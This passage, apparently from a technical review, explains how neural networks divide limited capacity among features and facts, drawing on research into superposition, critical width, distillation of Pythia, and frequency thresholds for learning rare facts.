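| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |

A feature gets more capacity only if the marginal benefit per dimension is at least 2 × 1.67², or 5.56. The most important feature would still get a full dimension if this threshold were several times higher. The least important feature gets no capacity because even the first small amount would provide less than the required benefit.

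The total loss is 3.73. The dropped feature causes 0.40 of it, and the two middle features, which share the second dimension, cause 3.33. If the network gave the whole second dimension to one middle feature and dropped the other, the loss would be 10.4. With a kurtosis of 2, however, sharing would leave a loss of 1.37, higher than the 1.04 from dropping one of the middle features.

The first small amount of capacity given to the last feature would lower the loss at a rate of 2. The last feature gets none because the same amount lowers the loss almost three times as much when the middle features have it. With a third dimension, the middle features would have one dimension each, the rate at which extra capacity lowers the loss would fall to 2, and the last feature would be exactly at the threshold for receiving capacity.

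### Importance and rarity in the solution

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out what happens when one feature has importance V and all the others have importance 1. For six features in three dimensions, their formulas give these limits:

| Kurtosis k | Frequency of an on-off feature | Dropped when V is below | Whole dimension when V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 9% | 0.29 | 1.92 |
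| 101 | 1% | 0.033 | 2.43 |

As all the features become rarer, the importance a feature needs to avoid being dropped falls towards zero. The importance it needs to get a whole dimension rises, but never above 2.5. Rarity therefore widens the range of importance in which features share dimensions, mostly because features that would otherwise be dropped now get part of a dimension.

This table covers features that are all equally rare. The model also fixes their variance at 1, so rarer features take larger values when active. To compare features of different rarity, suppose instead that each has its own frequency p and that its active values are +1 or −1 regardless of p. The derivation still works if the features are first rescaled to variance 1. The marginal value of capacity is then (1 − p)²v²/2 for the first small increment and 2p²v² for the last.

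For v = 1, reducing a feature's frequency from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the value of the first sliver of capacity from 0.41 to 0.49, but cuts the value of the last from 0.02 to 0.0002. Rarity therefore has little effect on whether the feature should get any capacity, but greatly reduces how much it should get. If two features with these frequencies and equal v share one dimension, the common one gets 0.92 of it and the rare one 0.08.

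The pair of features in the ReLU network behaved the same way because a feature's benefit and the interference it causes shrink together as it becomes rarer. The pentagon was different because its neighbouring directions interfered even when only one feature was active. In the quadratic model, interference always requires two active features, so rarity alone never drives a feature to zero at a given price. Whether a network drops a feature just because it is rare depends on the kind of interference its design produces.

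### What the derivation takes for granted

The general rule requires that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every division of the total capacity is achievable. Scherlis and colleagues prove both for the quadratic model, where some set of directions achieves any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to m.

The formula for Cᵢ also requires the features to be independent. Features that tend to occur together interfere more often, so how much one of them benefits from more capacity depends on which others share its dimensions. A single marginal value of capacity, the same for all features, is then not enough to determine how much each one gets.

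The argument concerns the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Shi and colleagues stress this gap and describe networks in which features shared neurons even though there was at least one dimension for every feature. The random starting weights assigned several features to the same neuron, and a penalty or noise during training kept them there. Overlap in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that capacity was scarce.

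### How trained networks compare

Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three hidden units, varying the importance of one feature and the rarity of all six. The measured capacities formed the same pattern as the calculated ones. As the varied feature grew more important, its capacity jumped from 0 to 1 when features were common but rose gradually when they were rare. The pattern kept its general shape when the researchers replaced the square in both the network and the target with a ReLU or a GELU (a smoothed ReLU). It also held with five hidden units instead of three.

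The reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues matched the quadratic formula less closely. It also dropped features of low importance and gave whole dimensions to important ones. But the capacity of the feature whose importance was varied stayed close to 1/2 over a large range of importances instead of changing smoothly. With six features in three dimensions, that feature still shared a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, whereas the formula would have given it a whole dimension.

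The reason is probably geometric. Scherlis and colleagues prove that whenever the capacities add up to m, the features fall into groups that occupy orthogonal subspaces. Features interfere only within their group, and the capacities in a group add up to the number of dimensions in its subspace. The quadratic model puts all its partly represented features into one large group, which can divide its dimensions in any proportion. The ReLU network tends to form small groups, such as pairs of features that point in opposite directions. The two features in a pair share one dimension, and each gets exactly half if their vectors are equally long.

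In a ReLU network, the capacity given to each feature therefore tends to take one of a few values, and moving a small amount from one feature to another may break up an arrangement that works well. In the quadratic model with k above 3, equally important features each get an equal share, m/n. Guo and colleagues found that the lowest-loss solution for a ReLU network can drop some features even when all are equally important, depending on the data and the width. ReLU networks still have a limited total capacity to divide among features, but the smooth formula for dividing it no longer applies.

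### Do networks use the whole budget?

The argument above assumes that the best network uses all its capacity. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spectral Superposition* with 3,200 trained ReLU networks, each with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. All features in a network appeared equally often, from every input in some networks to one in a hundred in others. In nearly all the networks, the features' capacities added up to almost exactly the number of hidden dimensions.

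Another proof shows that a full capacity budget forces features into separate groups. It uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, which measures how strongly the features together cover each direction in the hidden layer. If the budget is full, each feature lies in a subspace of the hidden layer that F stretches by a single factor. Within that subspace, a feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length.

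To study budgets that are nearly full, Ivanov and colleagues assign each feature a leverage, which is the capacity it would have if the hidden layer were rescaled so that the directions covered it evenly. Leverages always add up to the number of dimensions in use, and no feature's capacity exceeds its leverage, so the unused part of the budget is the sum of leverage minus capacity over all features. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a leverage of 1 and a capacity of about 0.74, which leaves about 0.53 of the two-dimensional budget unused.

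When features were rare, the total capacity in the trained networks fell slightly below the width, even though the directions still spanned every dimension. The shortfall came from features spread across several parts of the layer. In theory, if a network uses 98 per cent of its budget, the features that lose at least a fifth of their leverage to overlap can hold at most a tenth of the total leverage. The assumption that a network uses its full budget is therefore a close approximation when features are rare.

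A network can use its full budget without giving it to the most valuable features. For example, a network that gave one dimension each to m randomly chosen features would also have a total capacity of exactly m. The main experiments can't test whether capacity goes to the features with the highest marginal value, because all features in them were equally important. Ivanov and colleagues show that, for equally frequent features, symmetric arrangements with a full budget are fixed points at which training stops moving features between groups. But a fixed point need not have the lowest loss, so training could stop at one that leaves out a more valuable feature.

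## How network width changes which features are represented

A network can use all of its capacity in two ways. It can give some features a usable share and drop the rest, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. Or it can give every feature a small share, which causes interference among all of them and which they call strong superposition. The arrangement a trained network ends up with depends on the width of the layer, how many features are active at once, and the training procedure.

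### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues trained the ReLU network on up to 10,240 features with equal importance weights but different frequencies. In most runs, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes the frequencies fall more steeply. The values of active features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and inputs had one active feature on average.

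The researchers controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step. A feature's direction survives only if the loss lengthens it enough to offset the shrinking, and this effect is weak for rare features. They also tried negative weight decay, which pulls every direction towards a length of 1. The largest networks represented about m features with a weight decay of 0.1 and all the features with a weight decay of −1.

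Under weak superposition, nearly all of the loss comes from the dropped features, whose outputs are zero. The average squared value of an active feature is 4/3 here, because the values run up to 2 instead of 1. This gives

loss ≈ 4/3 × (the summed frequency of the dropped features)

Suppose six features have frequencies of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and a layer of width 3 keeps the first three. The dropped frequencies add up to 0.1, so the predicted loss is about 0.13. The trained networks had slightly higher losses than predicted because they did not reproduce the represented features perfectly.

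The benefit of a wider layer then depends on the total frequency of the less common features. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, and there are far more features than dimensions, the total frequency of all but the m most common features is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). Doubling the width halves the loss when α is 2 but lowers it by only 13 per cent when α is 1.2. When frequencies fell exponentially or linearly, the loss did not follow a power law.

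Under strong superposition the network represents every feature, so the loss comes from interference between features. In a layer of width m, the squared dot products of a unit vector with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Two unrelated directions therefore have a squared dot product of about 1/m. The loss counts squared errors, so it also falls roughly as 1/m, and doubling the width roughly halves it. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to a power of 1/m and found an exponent of 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

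This rule fails when the frequencies fall very steeply. Once α exceeded about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, at a rate that again depended on the frequencies. A layer of width m can hold only about m²/2 directions whose overlaps are all equally small, and in the trained networks the frequent features occupied those directions. The rare features had larger overlaps, in some networks so large that their directions nearly coincided. These features still count as represented because their directions are long enough, but some are so hard to distinguish that they can lose most of their usefulness.

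At the same width, networks with strong superposition had a lower loss than networks with weak superposition. So most of the features missing under weak superposition were missing because weight decay removed them, even though keeping them would have lowered the loss. Negative weight decay has the opposite problem, because it maintains a feature's direction whether or not representing the feature lowers the loss. To find out whether the loss itself leads narrow networks to drop features, researchers have to train them without weight decay of either sign.

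### Dropping features that are all alike

Guo and colleagues did this with networks of 10,000 features and no weight decay. The main experiments varied only the width. In these experiments, every feature had the same importance and frequency, and active values again ranged from 0 to 2. On average, 50 features were active on each input, so each feature had a frequency of 0.5 per cent.

In narrow layers, the features separated into two groups, one whose directions had lengths of around 1 and another whose directions had shrunk almost to zero. Since the features were statistically identical, random differences in the starting weights or the training samples presumably determined which ones the network dropped.

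As the layer became wider, the represented group grew until it included every feature. To track this growth, the researchers used an effective count of represented features:

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

If k directions have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. The fraction r/n rose smoothly to 1, and the width at which it reached 1 is the critical width. The network is in a partial phase below this width and a full phase above it. Because r was larger than m at every width, features shared dimensions even in the partial phase, when the network left some features out.

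Incomplete training probably does not explain the missing features. Every direction started with a length of 1, so training shrank the ones that vanished. Extending training from 30,000 steps to 50,000 did not change the results, and runs from ten random starting points gave almost the same loss and the same fraction of represented features.

In the partial phase, the loss fell slowly as the layer widened, because most of it came from the dropped features. In the full phase, it fell approximately as 1/m, as it had under strong superposition.

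### The critical width

The change from one phase to the other depends on the relative size of two errors. Dropping a feature of frequency p adds about 4p/3 to the loss at any width. Representing the feature causes error through interference, which weakens as the layer widens.

To estimate the interference, Guo and colleagues treated it as random noise with a normal distribution. Each active feature contributes to the noise in proportion to its squared overlap, which is about 1/m. With 50 active features and a width of 265, the noise on a reading has a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the average active value is 1. With the bias that best balances false readings against weakened true ones, and in the limit of many rare features, the loss on each represented feature comes to

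(2/3) × p² × r × ln(1/p) / m

where ln is the natural logarithm. This loss is proportional to r because every additional represented feature adds noise to the readings of all the others. The total over r represented features is therefore proportional to r², while each feature the network represents saves a fixed 4p/3. Setting the marginal cost equal to the saving gives the best number of features to represent:

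r = m / (p ln(1/p))

or n if this is larger. The network reaches n at the critical width, which for these data is

m* = Ē ln(n/Ē)

Here Ē is the mean number of active features, np. With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the critical width is 50 × ln(200), or about 265. A narrower layer should represent about 38 features per dimension and drop the rest.

The network does better to drop some features until its width reaches 265, because keeping a feature in a fully represented set also worsens the readings of the other 9,999. The marginal value of a feature's capacity has to include this harm. Counting only the feature's own error would halve the threshold to 133 dimensions, where that error is about the same whether the network keeps the feature or drops it.

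The figure of 265 gives only the approximate width at which the transition occurs. Guo and colleagues treated trained networks with widths of 350 or more as in the full phase. The constant factor in front of Ē ln(n/Ē) also depends on how much active values vary. In trained networks, more variable values lowered the critical width, whereas the simple formula predicts that they should raise it. A numerical solution of the same theory gave the right direction. The number of features per dimension also peaked near the transition, whereas the formula implies that it stays constant in the partial phase.

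The way the critical width grows is more reliable, and the experiments confirmed it for different values of Ē. Taking the constant as 1 gives these widths:

| Number of features n | Mean number active Ē | Ē ln(n/Ē) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 265 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 380 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 495 |

If the number of features active on each input stays the same, a network needs less than twice the width to represent a hundred times as many possible features. Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 increases the required width by almost as much. The pressure on a network to drop features therefore depends much more on how many are active at once than on how many exist.

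Even when the average number of active features stays the same, the number can vary widely from one input to the next. When Guo and colleagues increased this variation, which means that features tended to be active together, the critical width rose.

### Why rare features enter last

When features differ in frequency, which ones the network represents is no longer arbitrary. Guo and colleagues made the frequencies fall as a power of rank and found that, in the partial phase, the network was more likely to represent the more frequent features. In their theory, the network adds features from most to least frequent as the layer widens.

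The reason lies in the errors on a represented feature, which arise both when it is active and when it is absent. Let A be the average squared error while the feature is active, and B the average squared error while it is absent and interference produces a false reading. The loss on the feature is then pA + (1 − p)B. Dropping it would cost about 4p/3, so representing it reduces the loss on that feature by

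p(4/3 − A) − (1 − p)B

The first term shrinks in proportion to the feature's frequency. The second hardly changes, because a rare feature is absent from almost all inputs, and false readings add to the loss on all of those inputs. If A is 0.3 and B is 0.002, for example, representing a feature that is active on 0.5 per cent of inputs lowers the loss by about 0.003, but representing one that is active on 0.1 per cent raises it by about 0.001. The break-even frequency is about 0.19 per cent.

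When a feature is rarer, the harm it causes by interfering with other features shrinks along with the benefit of representing it, as it does when two features share a dimension. This interference therefore doesn't particularly disadvantage rare features.

Unequal frequencies raised the critical width, since the rarest features were now rarer than average and were worth representing only in a layer with less noise. They also lowered the loss, because the network could give more of the layer to the features that occurred most often.

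Guo and colleagues measured this adaptation by calculating each feature's leverage after scaling all represented directions to the same length. In the networks they measured, the most frequent feature occurred about five times as often as the average one. Even in the full phase, the more frequent features had more leverage. Their directions overlapped less with the others, so they received less noise and needed biases that were less negative. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but overestimated their size.

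The frequent features also had slightly shorter vectors, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments under strong superposition, frequent features had longer ones. In both sets of experiments, frequent features overlapped less with other features, so overlap is a better guide than vector length to how well a network represents a feature it has kept.

The boundary between kept and dropped features blurs when frequencies fall steeply. Guo and colleagues found two separate groups when the power law's exponent was at most about 1. With an exponent of 2, the lengths declined continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest, even in narrow layers. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent close to 1 for token frequencies in ordinary text. If feature frequencies inside a language model follow a similar power law, the model would be near the point where the sharp division disappears, and many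 rare features might be represented weakly rather than clearly kept or dropped.

### Evidence from the output layers of language models

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of strong superposition in four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the token's row of weights in the output layer as the feature's direction.

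Every token had a row of non-zero length, although the vocabulary was much larger than the width, m. The average squared overlap between rows scaled to equal length fell roughly as 1/m. The researchers also measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted them to a power of 1/m plus a constant, which could differ for each combination of model family and text collection. The best-fitting exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 expected under strong superposition.

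These measurements are consistent with a network that drops nothing, but each has other possible explanations. A language model can benefit from a non-zero row even for a useless token, because a row of zeros would give the token the same score in every context, and the model could not lower its probability where it is implausible. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of strong superposition in language models. A non-zero row therefore doesn't show that the model represents a rare token well. The overlaps are also weak evidence, because random directions would have an average squared overlap of 1/m too.

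How to interpret the fitted exponent depends on what the features are. If they have the frequencies of tokens, with α near 1, weak superposition predicts that the loss hardly falls as the layer widens, which does not match the data. But a model's internal features may be more abstract than tokens and have a steeper frequency distribution. With α near 2, a network that represented only its m most frequent features would also have a loss proportional to 1/m, so the exponent alone cannot distinguish these cases.

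Wider language models usually have more layers as well, which makes the effect of width harder to isolate. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two by fitting the loss to a sum of four terms. One term falls with training time, one is proportional to 1/m, one is inversely proportional to the number of layers, and the last is a constant. The formula fitted the Pythia models and also Chinchilla, a larger set of models of many shapes. Liu and Gore had only six Pythia models for estimating the width term, the depth term and the constant, and they call that evidence less conclusive than the evidence on training time. The main fits also set the exponents in advance, so they show that 1/m is compatible with the data but don't rule out nearby exponents.

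In the rival explanation, which Liu and Gore describe as the mainstream view, a network learns the more frequent or important features first, and the loss falls as a power law because feature frequencies in the data follow a power law. Larger models would then perform better because they learn more of the rare features. Liu and Gore suggest that both explanations may be right at different times. Feature frequencies may determine the rate of improvement early in training, and more general mechanisms may determine it later.

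Shi and colleagues object that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes the whole network's loss fall. Most of a language model's computation happens in earlier layers, whose features need not correspond to tokens. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the network's width or the features' statistics. That would be a stronger test than matching an exponent, because the theory could fail it even if the loss kept falling as 1/m.

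### Narrow copies of a language model

Another way to study width is to train narrower networks to imitate a language model, a procedure called distillation. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) applied it to Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers of width 1,024. They wanted to know whether the number of features in this teacher model could predict how well a narrower student would perform.

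They first estimated the teacher's features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They found 28,665 features in use in the teacher's twelfth layer, with an average of 218 active at a time. The formula Ē ln(n/Ē) gives a critical width of about 1,065 for this layer, and 1,147 and 1,186 for two others.

Next they trained students with widths from 128 to 1,024 and the same number of layers. The loss measured how far a student's predictions differed from the teacher's, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The table sets the loss at which each student levelled off beside the number of features the formula says it must drop:

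| Student width | Features dropped, according to the formula | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

To predict the loss, Sarkar and Deka assumed that each student keeps the most important features and drops the rest completely. They defined importance as a feature's average squared activation, which combines how often the feature occurs with how strong it is. They summed the importance of the dropped features, multiplied the sum by one constant and added another, and the results closely matched the five losses. According to this prediction, the narrowest student can drop 88 per cent of the features with only a moderate increase in loss because most of them have very little importance.

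The second constant is large, however. A student as wide as the teacher still had a loss of 0.586, and by the formula, dropped features account for almost none of it. Short training may explain part of this loss. The students were trained on about 490 million tokens. The teacher was trained on about 286 billion, according to Liu and Gore's figures for the Pythia models. When Sarkar and Deka trained the narrowest student for a third longer, its loss fell by another 2.8 per cent.

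The students also differed in parameter count, from about 18 million in the narrowest to about 405 million in the widest, so their storage capacities differed too. A shortage of storage could produce the same ordering of losses even if every student had enough dimensions for all the features. To separate the effects of width and storage, researchers would need students of different widths with the same number of parameters.

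The threshold is approximate. The autoencoders can find only features that the teacher already represents, and in one layer they found 28,665, more than the 27,568 the formula allows. The count also depends on how the researchers set up the autoencoders, whose list had 32,768 entries. The formula also assumes that every kept feature is perfectly preserved, but Guo and colleagues found that interference still causes errors in layers wide enough to represent every feature.

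Sarkar and Deka also trained simple classifiers to detect six broad properties of a text from the hidden states, such as whether it was in French, contained computer code or concerned medicine. All six remained detectable in the student of width 128, with accuracies within three percentage points of the teacher's. The classifier for French, for example, was right 99.4 per cent of the time with the teacher and 98.9 per cent with the student.

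Sarkar and Deka suggest that hundreds of finer features support each broad property, so a student can lose most of them and still recognise French. The dropped features would then be mostly narrow ones with little individual effect on the loss. This fits the prediction that a narrow layer keeps frequent and strong features, but Sarkar and Deka did not observe any particular feature disappearing. They calculated the number of lost features from the formula and left the search for individual ones to later work.

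## How language models divide storage between common and rare facts

Early studies found that the facts language models lack are mostly rare ones. As *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* recounts, Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. That year, Mallen and colleagues showed that models answer questions about obscure subjects unreliably, even when a system that looks up the answer succeeds.

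An ordinary language model stores facts alongside grammar, style and everything else that helps it predict text, and all of these compete for the same parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter suggests that small models simply run out of storage, but it comes from models trained only on biographies, all equally common. Gu and colleagues worked out how the best possible model would divide its storage, then trained models to see whether they divided theirs the same way.

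### The best possible learner with M bits

In this theory, the facts about the world are drawn at random. A person was born in 1996 in one possible world and in 1999 in another, and the training text reveals which world is real. A trained model holds part of this information. Gu and colleagues measure how much with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the world.

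An optimal bounded-capacity learner is the training procedure with the lowest expected loss among all procedures whose models hold at most M bits. The definition leaves out architecture, optimiser and training length.

Suppose a fact contains H bits of information, so a model that doesn't know it incurs an extra H bits of loss whenever the text states it. If the fact comes up on a fraction f of all tokens, storing it lowers the average loss by fH. Storing it also takes H bits, so the reduction per bit of storage is f, however much information the fact contains. A 16-bit birth date and a one-bit pronoun are therefore equally good uses of storage if they come up equally often.

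If all facts have the same frequency p, every bit is worth the same wherever it goes, and the lowest possible loss is

F(M) = C + p × max(H_tot − M, 0)

where H_tot is the total information in the facts and C is the loss that remains when the model knows them all. With a million facts of 10 bits each, a model with 2 million bits of storage can hold a fifth of the information, and one with 4 million can hold two fifths. Knowledge grows in a straight line with capacity, as Allen-Zhu and Li had found.

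### Competition with web text

A dataset dense in facts usually makes up a small fraction of the training tokens, and most of the rest is web text. Gu and colleagues call this fraction the mixing ratio, r. Some patterns in web text help with prediction far more than others. The best learner stores the most useful patterns first, so each additional bit it stores lowers the loss by less than the one before.

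Dividing the storage is like filling a knapsack with goods that come in any quantity. The best strategy is to pack whichever good adds the most value per unit of space and to switch when another would add more. The same condition, equal marginal value, determines how a layer's dimensions should be divided.

Suppose a model has 100 million bits of storage, all filled with web text. One more bit for web text would lower the average loss by 3 billionths of a bit, and this benefit shrinks by a factor of 2.43 with each doubling of capacity. The fact dataset contains 20 million bits, and each fact comes up once in a billion tokens, so a bit spent on facts always lowers the loss by one billionth of a bit. An extra bit is therefore better spent on web text until capacity reaches about 235 million bits, where the two benefits are equal.

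| Total storage (million bits) | Used for web text | Used for facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 235 | 235 | 0 |
| 245 | 235 | 10 |
| 255 | 235 | 20 |
| 400 | 380 | 20 |

The model with 200 million bits has ten times the storage needed to hold all the facts, but the best use of that storage includes none of them. A model 28 per cent larger should store them all.

To find the switching point in general, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, C + A/M^α, which is approximately true of real models. One more bit then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). Web text makes up a fraction 1 − r of the mixture, and a fact with frequency p within its own dataset has frequency rp overall. Facts are therefore worth storing when

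rp > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so a fact has to exceed a threshold frequency proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The exponent is α + 1 because the value of an extra bit depends on the slope of the loss curve, which shrinks faster than the loss.

### Experiments with synthetic biographies

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These details contain about 46 bits of information per person, not counting the name, based on the number of possible values for each. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with the Pythia architecture on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

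In one series, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. The table shows its average accuracy over three runs at each mixing ratio. Random guessing scores 0.44 per cent.

| Mixing ratio r | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 |
| 0.40 | 40.4 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 |

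The model learned almost nothing from the biographies up to a ratio of 0.25, even though they contain about 15 million bits and the model could hold 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

For a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80 per cent at 0.4. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers fixed the ratio and varied the model's size, and at higher ratios the jump came at a smaller size. The loss on the biographies changed abruptly too, which matters because counting only exact answers can make gradual learning look sudden.

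Much longer training didn't help. At a ratio of 0.2, the 70-million-parameter model trained for 16 times as long and saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which trained only on biographies, had needed a third as many appearances to learn them. The larger model's accuracy also stayed near zero after it trained for four times as long and saw each biography about 200 times.

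Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for simple skills, such as calculating the slope of a line through two points. The model could not have memorised the answers, because its training data included less than 5 per cent of the possible problems and it still solved 60 per cent of new ones.

To measure the threshold frequency directly, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. The biographies made up 1 per cent of the training data. For each model size, they ranked the groups from most to least frequent and found the first one on which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.152. Separately, they fitted the loss on web text and found α ≈ 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283.

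The measured exponent implies that doubling a model's size lowers the threshold about 2.2-fold, compared with a predicted 2.4-fold. A tenfold increase lowers it about 14-fold, compared with a predicted 19-fold. The prediction is fairly close for one based only on the web-text loss.

### Making facts more frequent

The theory implies that a model could learn more facts from a smaller dataset. If the mixing ratio stays the same, discarding some biographies makes the rest appear more often and may lift them above the threshold. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2. The number of appearances in the table is estimated from the 200 in the longer run.

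| Biographies kept | Length of training | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Standard | about 50 | 0.4 |
| 100% | Four times longer | about 200 | near zero |
| 62.5% | Standard | about 80 | 1.2 |
| 56.25% | Standard | about 90 | 39.8 |
| 50% | Standard | about 100 | 37.5 |
| 25% | Standard | about 200 | 23.5 |

Accuracy appears to be measured across all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers discarded. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies recalled about 94 per cent of the facts in them.

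This experiment separates a fact's frequency from its number of appearances. The model saw each biography about 200 times in both the longer run on the full set and the standard run on a quarter of it, but it learned almost nothing in the first run and almost everything in the second. Near the threshold, keeping 56.25 per cent of the biographies instead of 62.5 per cent raised accuracy from 1 to 40 per cent, although it made each biography only 11 per cent more frequent.

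The researchers also made facts more frequent without discarding any. To the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies and their paraphrases, they added short entries giving only a person's name, birth date and occupation. They kept the mixing ratio at 0.1. When the entries had 10 per cent as many tokens as the original text, each fact became about twice as frequent, and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30 per cent, each fact was about three times as frequent, and the model learned 20 times as many. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes related work by Ye and colleagues, who also found that pruning the training data can improve how a model uses limited storage.

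Because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves, these results are strong evidence that frequency determines whether a model learns a fact. The evidence that storage moves from web text to facts is weaker. Such a transfer should raise the loss on web text, which did rise from 2.668 to about 2.687 in the runs that learned many biographies. But it also rose to 2.688 in the run that kept 62.5 per cent, which learned almost no biographies. The researchers ran most of these settings only once because of the cost of training.

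### Storage as compression

In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar threshold from data compression theory. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to record. The full description of a text then has two parts, the model itself and a code for whatever the model fails to predict. If the model can hold only C bits, the best use of them is to store whatever shortens the code most. Grammar comes first because it recurs in every sentence, then common facts, then rarer ones.

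To turn this into a scaling law, Pan and colleagues assume that the i-th most common piece of knowledge has a frequency proportional to 1/i^s, with s above 1, and that the error on each piece shrinks exponentially as the model uses more bits to store that piece. Each additional bit therefore reduces the error by less than the previous one, whereas in the theory of Gu and colleagues every bit of a fact is worth the same.

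If each bit halves the remaining error, for example, a piece of knowledge that is eight times as common as another should get three more bits. Every piece that the model stores then contributes equally to the remaining loss, and pieces below a certain frequency get no bits.

With these assumptions, the avoidable part of the loss falls as 1/C^(s−1). The number of pieces stored grows in proportion to C, so the frequency of the rarest stored piece falls as 1/C^s. If α is the loss exponent s − 1, this threshold frequency is proportional to 1/C^(α+1), the law Gu and colleagues derived. The two theories give the same exponent because both minimise the prediction loss with a fixed number of bits.

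The compression theory also relates this exponent, α, to s, which measures how quickly knowledge becomes rarer in the data. An α of 0.283 would imply an s of about 1.28. Pan and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on synthetic data and estimated that s for FineWeb-Edu is between 1.35 and 1.5, slightly above the implied value.

In one set of experiments, the frequencies of different people's biographies followed a power law. Small models lowered the loss only on the most frequent group, and larger models also improved on progressively rarer groups. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many times it went through the data. The researchers conclude that a model can make such errors because it lacks storage, even when it has seen the fact many times.

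### Whether training finds the best division

Both theories describe the best possible model. One test of whether training produces it is how quickly accuracy rises once the mixing ratio passes the threshold. In the best model, facts displace patterns from web text, starting with the least valuable. If the facts need only a small part of the storage, the last patterns displaced are worth little more than the first, so the model should go from storing none of the facts to storing all of them over a narrow range of mixing ratios.

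For the model with 70 million parameters, the biographies would take up about a tenth of the 140 million bits of capacity. The formulas above then imply that r/(1 − r) has to rise by only about 15 per cent between the point where the model learns the first fact and the point where it learns the last. If learning starts at a ratio of 0.3, it should be complete at about 0.33. The trained model had learned only 27.5 per cent of the facts at 0.35 and 58 per cent at 0.45. Assuming a capacity of 1 bit per parameter instead would raise the predicted end point only to about 0.37. The trained models therefore learned fewer facts above the threshold than the best possible model would.

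Learning times also suggest that training matters. At ratios above 0.4, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy was proportional to 1/r, as it would be if the model needed to see each fact a fixed number of times. At lower ratios, the number of steps rose much faster as r fell. At 0.25, reaching 40 per cent accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to higher ratios. If the best model leaves a fact out, further training should never make the model retain it permanently, but a run of limited length can't rule out very slow learning.

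Gu and colleagues also saw a threshold in a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on only a billion tokens, including 10,000 biographies. That is far too few tokens to fully train a model of that size, so an abrupt threshold can appear even when the theory's assumption of sufficient training doesn't hold.

Results on data in which all facts are equally common may agree with the formula, although they look like another exception. Pan and colleagues found that the loss on such data stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size, then fell sharply and levelled off. The formula for equally frequent facts predicts a straight decline from the first bit of storage. That decline has the same shape as the observed curve when model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because a model with a tenth of the necessary storage removes only a tenth of the avoidable loss.

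Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how training causes networks to lose rare material. They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each of which involved predicting numbers from several underlying features. Width, rather than storage, limited these networks. A feature's value was the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength, and the researchers proved that the best network of width N keeps the N most valuable features. Trained networks closely followed this prediction, and training for up to ten times longer did not lower the loss further.

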